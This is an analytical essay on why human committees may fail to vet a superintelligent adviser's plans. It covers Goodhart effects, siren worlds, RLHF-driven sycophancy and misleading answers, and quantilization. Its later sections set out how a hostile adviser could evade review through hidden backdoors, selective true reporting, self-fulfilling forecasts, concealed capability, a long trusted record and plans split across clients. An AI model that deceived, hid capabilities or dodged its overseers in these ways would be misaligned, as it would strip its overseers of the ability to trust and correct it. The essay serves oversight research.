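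But reviewers need some idea of the simplest plan that would work to know that a plan is needlessly complicated, and they consulted the adviser because they had none. Some of the extra steps may also be precautions, such as follow-up examinations. And a simple plan can do great harm. DES treatment meant taking tablets, and a molecule of the best-known ozone-destroying refrigerant has only five atoms.

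### Ten thousand small changes

*The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, took the problem of combinations to an extreme. Some participants proposed goals for a very capable AI, and others explained how each goal would go wrong. Alexandros suggested an AI that does nothing its designer wouldn't approve of. It would contain a simulated copy of the designer and would have to submit every plan to that copy before acting.

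An anonymous commenter replied with the example of an AI that wants to make ten thousand tiny changes to the world. Each change is innocuous, but some combination of them adds up to a catastrophe. No human could read the full list of predicted consequences, so the AI would have to reduce it to the essentials. The commenter argued that an AI able to tell which details are morally important "is one that doesn't need the oversight". If that is right, human approval works only when it is unnecessary. Alexandros wrote that he had no valid response for the time being.

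Another participant, ArisKatsaris, denied that the conclusion follows. Because customers care about cost, a mechanic tells one that a repair will cost $200, without knowing whether this customer would rather have the money or a working car. A waitress mentions that the ice cream contains crushed peanuts, though the customer may not care at all or may have a serious allergy. Both know enough to report the detail but still need the customer to decide.

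ArisKatsaris is right about this. An adviser can know that a consequence might matter without knowing how much, and review is useful in that situation. If the adviser foresees that the ten thousand changes would together destroy a fishery, it can report that in one sentence, so the reviewers don't have to discover it themselves.

But his examples are easier than the commenter's. The waitress mentions peanuts because many people before her have learned that peanuts can be dangerous. Nobody had yet learned that DES could harm patients' daughters, so a doctor as careful as the waitress would not have warned the patients. Caution also makes the summary longer. If the adviser reports every change that could matter, and a reviewer spends one minute on each, ten thousand changes take about four working weeks. There are also 49,995,000 pairs of changes, and reviewing those at the same rate would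 take about 400 years full-time, so the reviewers have to trust the adviser to pick out the combinations that deserve attention.

One participant suggested that people should approve the rules the AI uses to make plans instead of the details of each plan. Reviewers would have less to read, but they would still depend on the AI's forecasts, because a rule such as "never endanger a fishery" protects the fish only if the AI can predict what will endanger them.

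### Events after the review

A plan has its effects after the review, when conditions may have changed. Suppose the committee correctly judges that the cancer protein is safe with every medicine now on sale, and approves it. Eight years later, another company introduces a popular blood pressure drug that stops the liver from breaking the protein down, and patients die from the combination. The committee could not have tested for this because the drug did not exist at the time of the review.

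A plan can also do harm without any new invention. People change their behaviour in response to it, as when landlords raise rents because every tenant has a subsidy. They also forget why a precaution was there and stop taking it, or use a product for purposes that its reviewers never considered.

Zhang and colleagues point out that two parts of a system can both be present throughout a test without interacting. The harm appears only when a later task uses both. Each new component also creates new combinations. In a system with three kinds of component and ten items of each kind, one new item can combine with at most one item from each of the other two kinds in 11² − 1 = 120 ways, and the reviewers would have to start checking again.

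Their solution is to keep checking while the system runs. A monitor examines only the combinations that the current task uses, before the resulting action takes effect. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27 per cent on the three sets of tasks, and the monitor checked between a fifth and a third of the actions. It is a good solution for software, which people can stop in the middle of a task. The ministry can monitor patients too, but it can detect heart damage only after the protein has caused it.

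This is why many people prefer reversible steps, since reviewers then don't have to foresee everything. If the ministry chose a protein that leaves the body within a day over a change to patients' genes, it could end the exposure as soon as it noticed a problem. *SABER* gives some support to this preference. Harm spread beyond its immediate target at an average rate of 8.9 per cent, but at 25.4 per cent in the tasks where agents could make lasting changes.

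Being able to reverse a plan protects people only from harms they notice in time. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to give the drug DES to pregnant women. Doctors could stop prescribing it immediately, but they could not undo its effects on the daughters of women who had already taken it.

A plan can also become irreversible gradually. A country that hands control of its power grid to an automatic system can easily go back to human operators in the first year. After twenty years, most of those operators have retired, colleges have stopped training new ones, and engineers have rebuilt the grid so that only the automatic system can manage it. Each decision along the way may have looked easy to undo. Judging whether a plan is reversible therefore requires predicting its consequences, and reviewers can get that prediction wrong for the same reasons as any other.

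### Options for which people have no concept

In the cases so far, the reviewers could have understood the harm if someone had described it. A doctor in 1947 would have understood the sentence "this drug can cause cancer in the patient's daughter". Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers options that people could not understand even with an explanation. He cannot give an example, because humans could conceive of any option he could describe. Instead he writes a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

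In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. The humans set up anteater farms, release the anteaters next to the colony and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans around. But they could not have anticipated it, and the humans could not have explained it, because ants have no concept of a farm.

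In another memoir, humans may only give advice to ants. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. Then a fungus infects the colonies. The humans understand the disease but cannot explain infection to an ant, and the colonies collapse. The restriction to advice keeps the humans from doing harm directly, but also from giving the help the ants need most.

Conitzer then lets the humans act, as long as the ants can recognise each action. The humans lead infected ants away from the nest, which slows the fungus down. They are not allowed to use an antifungal treatment, because no ant could understand what it was, and many colonies die. The restriction also doesn't rule out harm, because the ants could recognise every movement and still not see its purpose. Conitzer notes that the humans might lead healthy ants towards an anteater for the pleasure of killing the anteater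 at the last moment.

Similarly, a committee that approves only what it understands would refuse the equivalent of the antifungal, but it might accept a series of familiar actions whose combined purpose it could not describe.

The obvious objection to comparing people with ants is that people have language, writing and mathematics, and have repeatedly learned concepts their ancestors lacked. Nobody in the thirteenth century had the concept of a bacterium, but a patient teacher with a microscope could have explained it. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent system would be only moderately far ahead of people, so that a talented person could almost match its understanding of any single subject by studying it for a lifetime. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and mentions quantum physics, which people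 still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its development.

That example is weaker than it looks, because physicists who lack an intuitive picture of quantum mechanics can still calculate what a transistor will do. Reviewers don't need to understand an idea fully if they can test its consequences. The ant analogy also assumes a gap in understanding that teaching could never close, and nobody knows whether such a gap would exist between people and a superintelligent adviser. But even if years of study could close the gap, a committee with only three months to decide would not have time.

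## Can misleading advice arise without any intention to mislead?

An adviser that proposes whatever its reviewers will rate most highly tends to propose plans that they overrate, even if nothing in the system aims to fool them. Suppose the health ministry's adviser drafts 1,000 cancer treatments and submits the one it expects the committee to like best. That treatment usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the committee overrates it. Similarly, the company that wins an auction for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there.

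### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The reviewer's error is *e*, so V̂ = V + *e*. Suppose that V and *e* are independent across the 1,000 treatments and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The committee's errors are then about as large as the real differences between treatments.

The estimate V̂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking treatment appears to be worth

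√2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6.

Its true value is about 2.3 on average. V and e have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high total.

The committee has still done well. A treatment picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and the one it chose has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth less than 0. Searching more treatments also helps, because the best-looking of a million appears to be worth 6.9 but is really worth about 3.4. A committee that knew these distributions could correct for the exaggeration by halving every estimate.

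A larger skill gap makes the result worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average true value of a treatment with a given estimate is

V̂ / (1 + σ²).

With σ = 3, the treatment that looks best out of 1,000 appears to be worth 10.2 but is really worth about 1.0. It has about a one in seven chance of being worse than an average treatment.

The committee could add more reviewers and average their estimates. If 100 reviewers made independent errors, the error in their average would be a tenth as large as a single reviewer's, but averaging does not reduce errors they all share. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people's inconsistencies in rating AI output were skewed in particular directions, so more raters of the same kind would not have cancelled them out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's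 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### When a few errors are enormous

A bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when they are merely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols, if

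e^(cx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every c > 0

The first e here is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and X is the error. Wealth roughly follows this pattern, but height does not. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall, but if they have ten billion dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

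the average of V among plans with V̂ ≥ t → the average of V among all plans, as t → ∞.

So a plan with a high enough score is, on average, no better than one picked at random.

For example, let V follow the standard normal distribution again, but let the chance of an error larger than x be 1/x³ for every x above 1. Plans that score at least 4 are worth about 1.1 on average, those that score at least 10 about 0.3, and those that score at least 100 about 0.03. An error above 100 occurs in one plan in a million, while a true value above 10 occurs in only about one in 10²³, so nearly every plan that scores at least 100 does so because of an error. A committee that kept raising its threshold out of caution would end up with worse treatments.

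If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, the average true value instead keeps rising as the threshold goes up (as long as V has no upper limit). To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two automatic scoring models of the kind developers use to train chatbots. The scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but it is little evidence about a committee's errors on an unfamiliar medical treatment, which can be enormous, as when the committee overlooks a fatal side effect in millions of patients.

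The result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. A committee might judge excellent and terrible treatments perfectly but make errors about middling ones. Even if those errors follow a bell curve, the highest scores will go to middling treatments, because a large error about one of them is more common than a miracle cure.

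### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In these examples, extreme selection leaves the committee with an average treatment. The committee would end up with a worse one only if the plans that reviewers overrate most were also unusually bad. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong gave a reason to expect this.

Armstrong imagined a malicious superintelligent AI that can only design possible futures and show them to people, along with the steps to reach each one. It has to describe everything honestly, and people can inspect a future in any way they like before accepting it. He argued that the AI would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible wherever people inspect it and is as bad as possible everywhere else. People can check only a tiny part of a future, so the AI can hide a great deal.

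Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it, so a wide enough search for the future people would rate highest will find one. Suppose that one plan in a trillion is a siren and that sirens outscore everything else. A search through a thousand plans has about a one in a billion chance of including a siren. A search through a trillion has about a 63 per cent chance, and if it includes one, it will select it.

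He thought another kind of bad future, the "marketing world", would be a more general problem. It ranks first because everything in it serves to impress the inspectors, and it may be terrible in other ways as a result, even though it contains no hidden evil. On a smaller scale, a ministry might judge a health service by waiting times and patient surveys. The best-scoring plan might have doctors see each patient for three minutes and nurses spend their afternoons helping patients fill in the survey.

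In the comments, Armstrong explained why a marketing world would outscore a genuinely good one. He compared two superintelligences competing for the highest score on an inspector's scale. One looks after independent, happy people without forcing them to do anything. The other controls humanlike puppets that can appear to feel whatever it chooses. The second will probably win because it can use every puppet to raise the score, while the first also has to leave its people free.

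Adding more checks doesn't solve this. If people read a summary of each plan, run automated tests on the plans that pass, and then inspect the remaining plans by hand, the search will favour plans that do well at all three stages. Better checks make it harder for a bad plan to score highly, but they would remove the danger only if they covered everything important.

Some readers doubted that something could so easily look good without being good. One commenter pointed out that pursuing one good thing often brings others with it, as when clean water prevents several diseases. Another objected that no computer could search through whole futures. This is true, but the same problem can arise when an adviser searches through enough ordinary plans. Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal had inspired Armstrong's argument, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that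 evaluates its results. But when a human committee evaluates a superintelligent adviser's plans, the search is already more powerful than the evaluation.

### What happens when developers train on approval

Developers already select for approval when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a scoring model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

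Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest version, the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that does not, and let u be the answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection changes the rate of agreement by

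N × Cov(A, u^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreement is more common among the answers with high scores.

Suppose that answers are ranked by score from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest), and that the share agreeing with the user at rank u is 0.8u³. Agreement then rises from zero at the bottom to 80 per cent at the top, and averages 20 per cent overall. If the system returns the best of 10 answers, agreement rises to 62 per cent, and with the best of 100 it rises to 78 per cent. Selection greatly amplifies what may be only a mild preference for agreement among the raters, even though the system has no plan to flatter anyone.

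Under the same formula, selection makes the chatbot more truthful if corrections score higher than agreement, and it has little to amplify if the chatbot would almost never agree with the false belief in the first place. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that scoring models often gave agreement higher scores, and that this changed the system's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a scoring penalty for agreement, though it addresses only this fault.

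There is at least one well-known case outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

Flattery is fairly easy to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models on human approval could also make wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge whether the model had chosen the right answer from two options. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, so few people could have read one through in that time. In the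 programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid a bonus for correct judgements.

RLHF raised the rate at which people approved the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | People's overall error rate, before and after |
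|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model's training than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tended to write.

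Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to sabotage its work, and one detector spotted that model's flawed programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues also tried the detector on their own model, it did little better than chance. A reviewer who looks only for signs of deliberate deception could therefore miss misleading advice that arose by accident.

Later work weakens these results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), examined the code and found that the scoring model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could not tell which answer was correct. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could improve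 its score only by making its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming the score. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little but still did not game the score. So the original result depended on details of the set-up. However, they repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test human reviewers. They also accepted that optimising for human approval can give a system an incentive to mislead people.

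Wen's group replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the scoring model, because real reviewers often have no time to check an answer against a long document. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the scoring model, but not of hiding most of it from the model that had to answer. A superintelligent adviser would usually have the information it needs to give good advice, while its reviewers would lack information such as what the cancer protein does after twenty years.

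Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval rewards honest work when the scorer has the evidence to recognise it, and otherwise rewards persuasion. The error rates Wen and colleagues measured are a poor guide to current systems, which are far more capable than the small models in their study.

### Searching less

Armstrong suggested searching less thoroughly. People could decide what would count as a really great future and then choose at random among all the futures that qualify. Sirens and marketing worlds get the highest scores, but he expected them to be rare compared with futures that are simply good.

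People could also consider fewer futures. A thousand random ones would almost certainly include no siren, but probably nothing good either, and Armstrong guessed that people might have to look through a trillion to find a good one. He thought it would be better to consider only realistic choices. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about important matters lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.6 million. A siren is unlikely to be among that few, and some of the futures should be good because the decisions matter. He added that none of the choices could involve switching on an AI that itself searches for human approval.

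A commenter objected that narrowing a search does not necessarily raise the share of good futures in it. If someone divides a collection of futures into groups at random, each group will on average have the same share of good futures as the whole collection.

Armstrong replied that the share is not what matters when people choose the highest-scoring future. If 1 future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren, a random search through 10¹⁰² futures would find about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no sirens. With the same proportions, a search through 10¹²⁵ futures would find about 100,000 sirens, and one of them would score highest, leading to disaster.

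This answers the objection well, and the commenter said it made the argument much clearer. But it works only if sirens are much rarer than good futures, and people would need to know roughly how many of each there are to know when to stop searching. Another commenter doubted that sirens would be so rare. People trying to build an AI with good values may be more likely to get those values slightly wrong than exactly right, so many of the futures that look acceptable could contain a serious flaw. Choosing at random among them would then be dangerous too.

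The first commenter also objected that if score and true value are unrelated among the acceptable futures, choosing the top one is no worse on average than choosing at random. This agrees with what Kwa and colleagues later proved about heavy-tailed errors. Armstrong's remedy is an improvement only if the highest scores tend to go to worse futures. Another participant explained how this could happen. Among ordinary plans, the ones that look better usually are better. Among plans that are already excellent, real improvements become hard to find, but exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before, so extra effort goes increasingly into making plans look good, possibly at the expense of their quality. This seems plausible, but how soon it happens will depend on the task.

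Searching less also makes the adviser less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on how hard a system optimises would weaken all of its planning and execution, and that the extra safety would probably not justify this loss. It suggests that training systems not to plan far ahead is more promising, since this need not reduce their performance over shorter periods.

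Developers who use RLHF already limit the search by penalising a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the scoring model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose that a system behaves as before in 999 conversations out of 1,000, and in the remaining one gives an answer that the scoring model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average score rises by 10 points, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

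### Choosing at random among the better plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise way to search less, called quantilization. People start with a source of plans that they consider reasonably safe, such as the treatments that human experts might suggest. The system ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. Leaving aside ties, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) amounts to

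Q(x) = P(x) / q if plan x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise,

where P(x) is the chance that the original source would produce plan x, and Q(x) is the chance that the system will choose it.

The formula limits the danger because no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as originally. Suppose one in a million of the experts' suggestions would be a disaster. If the system chooses from the top 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan gets a perfect score. If the system always chose the highest-scoring plan, a disaster would be certain.

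*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Similarly, people who use quantilization only have to trust the source of the plans as a whole, not any particular plan.

In the bell-curve example, quantilization sacrifices surprisingly little true value. A random choice from the top 1 per cent has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best-looking of 1,000 plans. Choosing from the top 10 per cent lowers the average to about 1.2 but cuts the maximum risk of disaster to 1 in 100,000. The people in charge have to decide how to balance average value against the risk of disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the related problem of how a system could adjust the cut-off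 for itself as it learns.

The risk also grows with repeated use. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 independent choices have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

The hardest part is finding a trustworthy source of plans. If the plans come from an adviser that already selects for approval, many of them may be bad before the system chooses one at random. Plans from human experts would be safer, but they would rarely include anything superhuman. If experts proposed something like the cancer protein once in a trillion attempts, the system would choose it only once in ten billion draws, even if it ranked in the top 1 per cent. Making it a likely choice would require shrinking q to around one in a trillion, and the limit on the risk of disaster would then be too weak to protect anyone.

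## What could deliberately hostile advice achieve?

Suppose the health ministry's adviser wants something the committee would refuse, and can predict fairly well what the committee will check. The adviser can discard any draft it expects the committee to catch, and the committee sees only the draft the adviser submits.

### A design with a second function

The adviser could supply a design that does what the ministry asked for and also does something harmful. People would then pay for, build and maintain the harmful part. In *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design. A more ordinary case would be hospital software that schedules operations well and also lets an outsider change patients' records. Testers mostly check whether a product does its job, so they could miss a second function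 that stays idle until they have finished.

Careful reading of a design can fail to reveal sabotage, even though it seems safer than testing. Thompson (1984) described such a case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But the compiler is itself translated by an earlier version of the compiler, so Thompson made the altered version recognise the compiler's source code and put the alterations back each time. He could then delete them from the source code. Neither program's source code now showed any sign of the alterations, but the login program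 still accepted the secret password.

Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect people from software whose makers they can't trust. That slightly overstates the problem, because programmers later found a way to catch this trick by rebuilding the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. The check works because the suspect did not supply the second compiler. A committee that reads a plan also relies on software, laboratories and contractors to carry it out. If the adviser wrote the software that the committee uses to simulate the cancer protein, a careful reading of the proposal and a successful simulation may both provide little assurance.

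### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some hidden functions cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it use a secret key to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the sum requested.

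If the bank can only submit applications to the model and see the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. To find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no computer can do in a reasonable time.

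The second result covers a bank that can inspect the whole model and its training data, and here Goldwasser and colleagues proved much less. Their backdoors work for two fairly simple training methods, in which the company follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the initial random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program, and they do not cover the large language models that people now ask for advice.

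The theorem also doesn't show that a harmful plan written in words can be undetectable. The bank runs its model repeatedly, and the backdoor does nothing until somebody with the key alters an application. A tax reform has no such key, and any harm it does comes through wages, prices and people's behaviour, which reviewers can at least try to think through. The theorem applies directly if the advice includes a trained model, such as a program for reading cancer scans. It is also relevant if somebody has planted a backdoor in the adviser, which might then give sound advice for years until a question contained the key.

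Later work has found limits to this kind of concealment. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. In tests on four language models, the defender could learn the rule for every backdoor that worked. But the defender must first obtain the examples, and an attacker can make them rare. The 2022 proof still holds because its attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers, not in the labels.

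*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier job of deciding whether one particular input sets off a backdoor. It assumes that the attacker's method has to work for a trigger drawn at random. The defender can then succeed if the model belongs to a class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general.

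People can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers correctly except in a few cases. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the two answers. An attacker who has spoiled the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the program never receives that question. This method requires knowing how the correct answers to different questions are related, and nobody knows how to split "is this protein safe?" into random questions whose answers combine in the same way.

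### True statements that lead to a false conclusion

A hostile adviser can mislead a committee without telling it anything false. Suppose the cancer protein is useless, and laboratories have run 40 small trials of it. A useless drug passes such a trial 5 per cent of the time, and an effective one 80 per cent. The protein passed two of the 40 trials, the number expected by chance, and the adviser reports only those two.

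Each success is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the drug works, so the two together favour the drug by 256 to 1. A committee that started at even odds would become 99.6 per cent sure that the drug works. A fact-checker would find no mistake in the report, even though it leaves out the 38 failures. Each failure favours the opposite conclusion by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 to 1, and together they would leave almost no doubt that the drug doesn't work.

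The committee can protect itself by demanding every trial and assuming that anything the adviser leaves out is unfavourable. Medical regulators already ask companies to register trials in advance for this reason. This defence works when the committee knows what it should have received, but an adviser that understands the biology far better can leave out a consideration that nobody on the committee would have thought to ask about. Limiting the adviser to very short answers doesn't remove the problem either. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing an oracle to say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow manipulation. But it acknowledges that the content of the answers could still push human development in a chosen direction.

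### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Some predictions change what they predict. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to take their money out. If the forecast probability is p, the chance of a run becomes

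q = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The two are equal when p is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper has published it. An adviser that wants the bank to fail can choose the 90 per cent forecast. Reviewers who later compare its forecasts with what happened will find it well calibrated, because about nine in ten of the banks given that forecast will have failed.

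Even an adviser with no interest in banks might do the same if people reward it for accuracy. A common score is the squared error, (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 if not, and lower is better. The example's formula gives these averages:

| Published forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
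| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts has a reason to make the world more predictable. For example, it might get its best available score by announcing that a bank run is certain. The forecast is slightly wrong, but the panic it causes makes the outcome easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market.

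Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, including the squared error, can reward dishonesty when they do. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that make the best-scoring forecast almost honest, provided that the forecast's influence is limited, but they proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. An honest forecast could still bring down the bank, because 10 and 90 per cent are both honest forecasts.

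In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the model, with a penalty for experts who fail, and finds simple scoring rules that remove the reward for manipulation. The auditors would need some way to recognise manipulation. Another proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, rewards only forecasts that nobody reads.

The power to steer events this way also has limits. People who hear a forecast of a food shortage may stock up early and prevent it, and Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers whether a recognised oracle's market predictions might defeat themselves similarly. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that an AI which can only predict has to work through its readers' reactions. To bring about something very strange, it would have to find, among all the possible predictions, a strange one that people's reactions happen to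 confirm. A bank run is easier to cause because everyone already knows what to do when a bank is about to fail.

### A good record before one harmful plan

An adviser can also give excellent advice for years to get one harmful plan approved. The MIRI essay describes an AI that shows no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain of winning. Yudkowsky adds that such a system can choose its answers to hide how capable it is, so reviewers can't establish whether it is trustworthy by watching its behavior.

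An honest adviser and a hostile one waiting to do harm could both produce 100 good treatments in a row. If a committee began with a 1 in 10 suspicion that its adviser was hostile and waiting, and otherwise thought it honest, its suspicion should still be 1 in 10 after seeing that record. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from past results, puts the probability that the next treatment will also be good at 101/102, or about 99 per cent. But the rule treats the treatments as repeated draws from the same source, which may not hold if the adviser is waiting to do harm.

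The record does rule out careless advisers and impatient ones, and the patients have had 100 good treatments. The danger is that after so many successes the committee may cut its review from three months to three days, and the ministry may dismiss the toxicologists who seem to have nothing to do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off. A committee can avoid some of this by basing the length of each review on the harm the plan could do, whatever the adviser's record.

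### Plans that are harmful only together

A hostile adviser with several clients can divide a harmful plan among them. Suppose that, on its advice, a transport ministry moves food deliveries from lorries to electric trains, an energy ministry closes spare power stations it has hardly used in years, and a supermarket chain cuts its stocks from two weeks to two days. Each measure saves money, and each client's reviewers have good reasons to approve it. But after all three, a week-long power cut that the country could once have managed would leave its cities without food.

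Reviewers can each judge the plan in front of them correctly and still miss the harm the plans would cause together. Even a single office that read all the advice could not check every combination, because the number soon becomes too large for people to review. The adviser, however, can start from a harmful combination and work out which ministry should receive each part.

### How few pieces of advice it takes

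*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) used chess to measure how much a few well-chosen pieces of advice can change the result of a game. Two copies of the chess program Stockfish played each other at the level of a human past the beginner stage. The same program at full strength, which is better than the world champion, monitored the game and could choose a few of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average came from a million games.

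Without help, White scored 0.515. One expert move at a random point in the game made no useful difference (0.512), and five raised the score only to 0.585. When the helper instead stepped in only if it expected to gain at least as much by acting immediately as by waiting, one move raised the average to 0.705 and two raised it to 0.822. Humans waste good positions more often than the program does, so Keren cautiously estimates that one well-timed move would bring a human player to about 0.63.

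The helper in this study was on the player's side, so it is an inference that harmful moves would have a comparable effect. Their effect might be larger, because one blunder can lose a winning position, while one good move rarely wins a level game. It might also be smaller, because White played every suggested move without question, and a player who reviewed the suggestions would refuse the obvious blunders. The finding that applies best to hostile advice is the importance of timing. Someone who examined a random tenth of White's moves would miss a single decisive one nine times out of ten.

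### One attack or fifty

A hostile adviser has to decide how often to try. Suppose that review catches 90 per cent of attacks, and that each attempt is independent of the others. A single attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the adviser makes n attempts and the committee simply throws out the ones it catches, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 99.5 per cent for fifty attempts. But the committee will probably catch the first one. If it then stops using the adviser, the other 49 never happen. The adviser gets a harmful plan approved only if its first attack succeeds, so its chance is 10 per cent however many it had planned.

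The committee's response to a caught attack can therefore matter more than its detection rate. If it caught 99 per cent of attacks but kept using the adviser, there would still be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeded. A committee that catches only 90 per cent but stops using the adviser after catching the first attack does much better.

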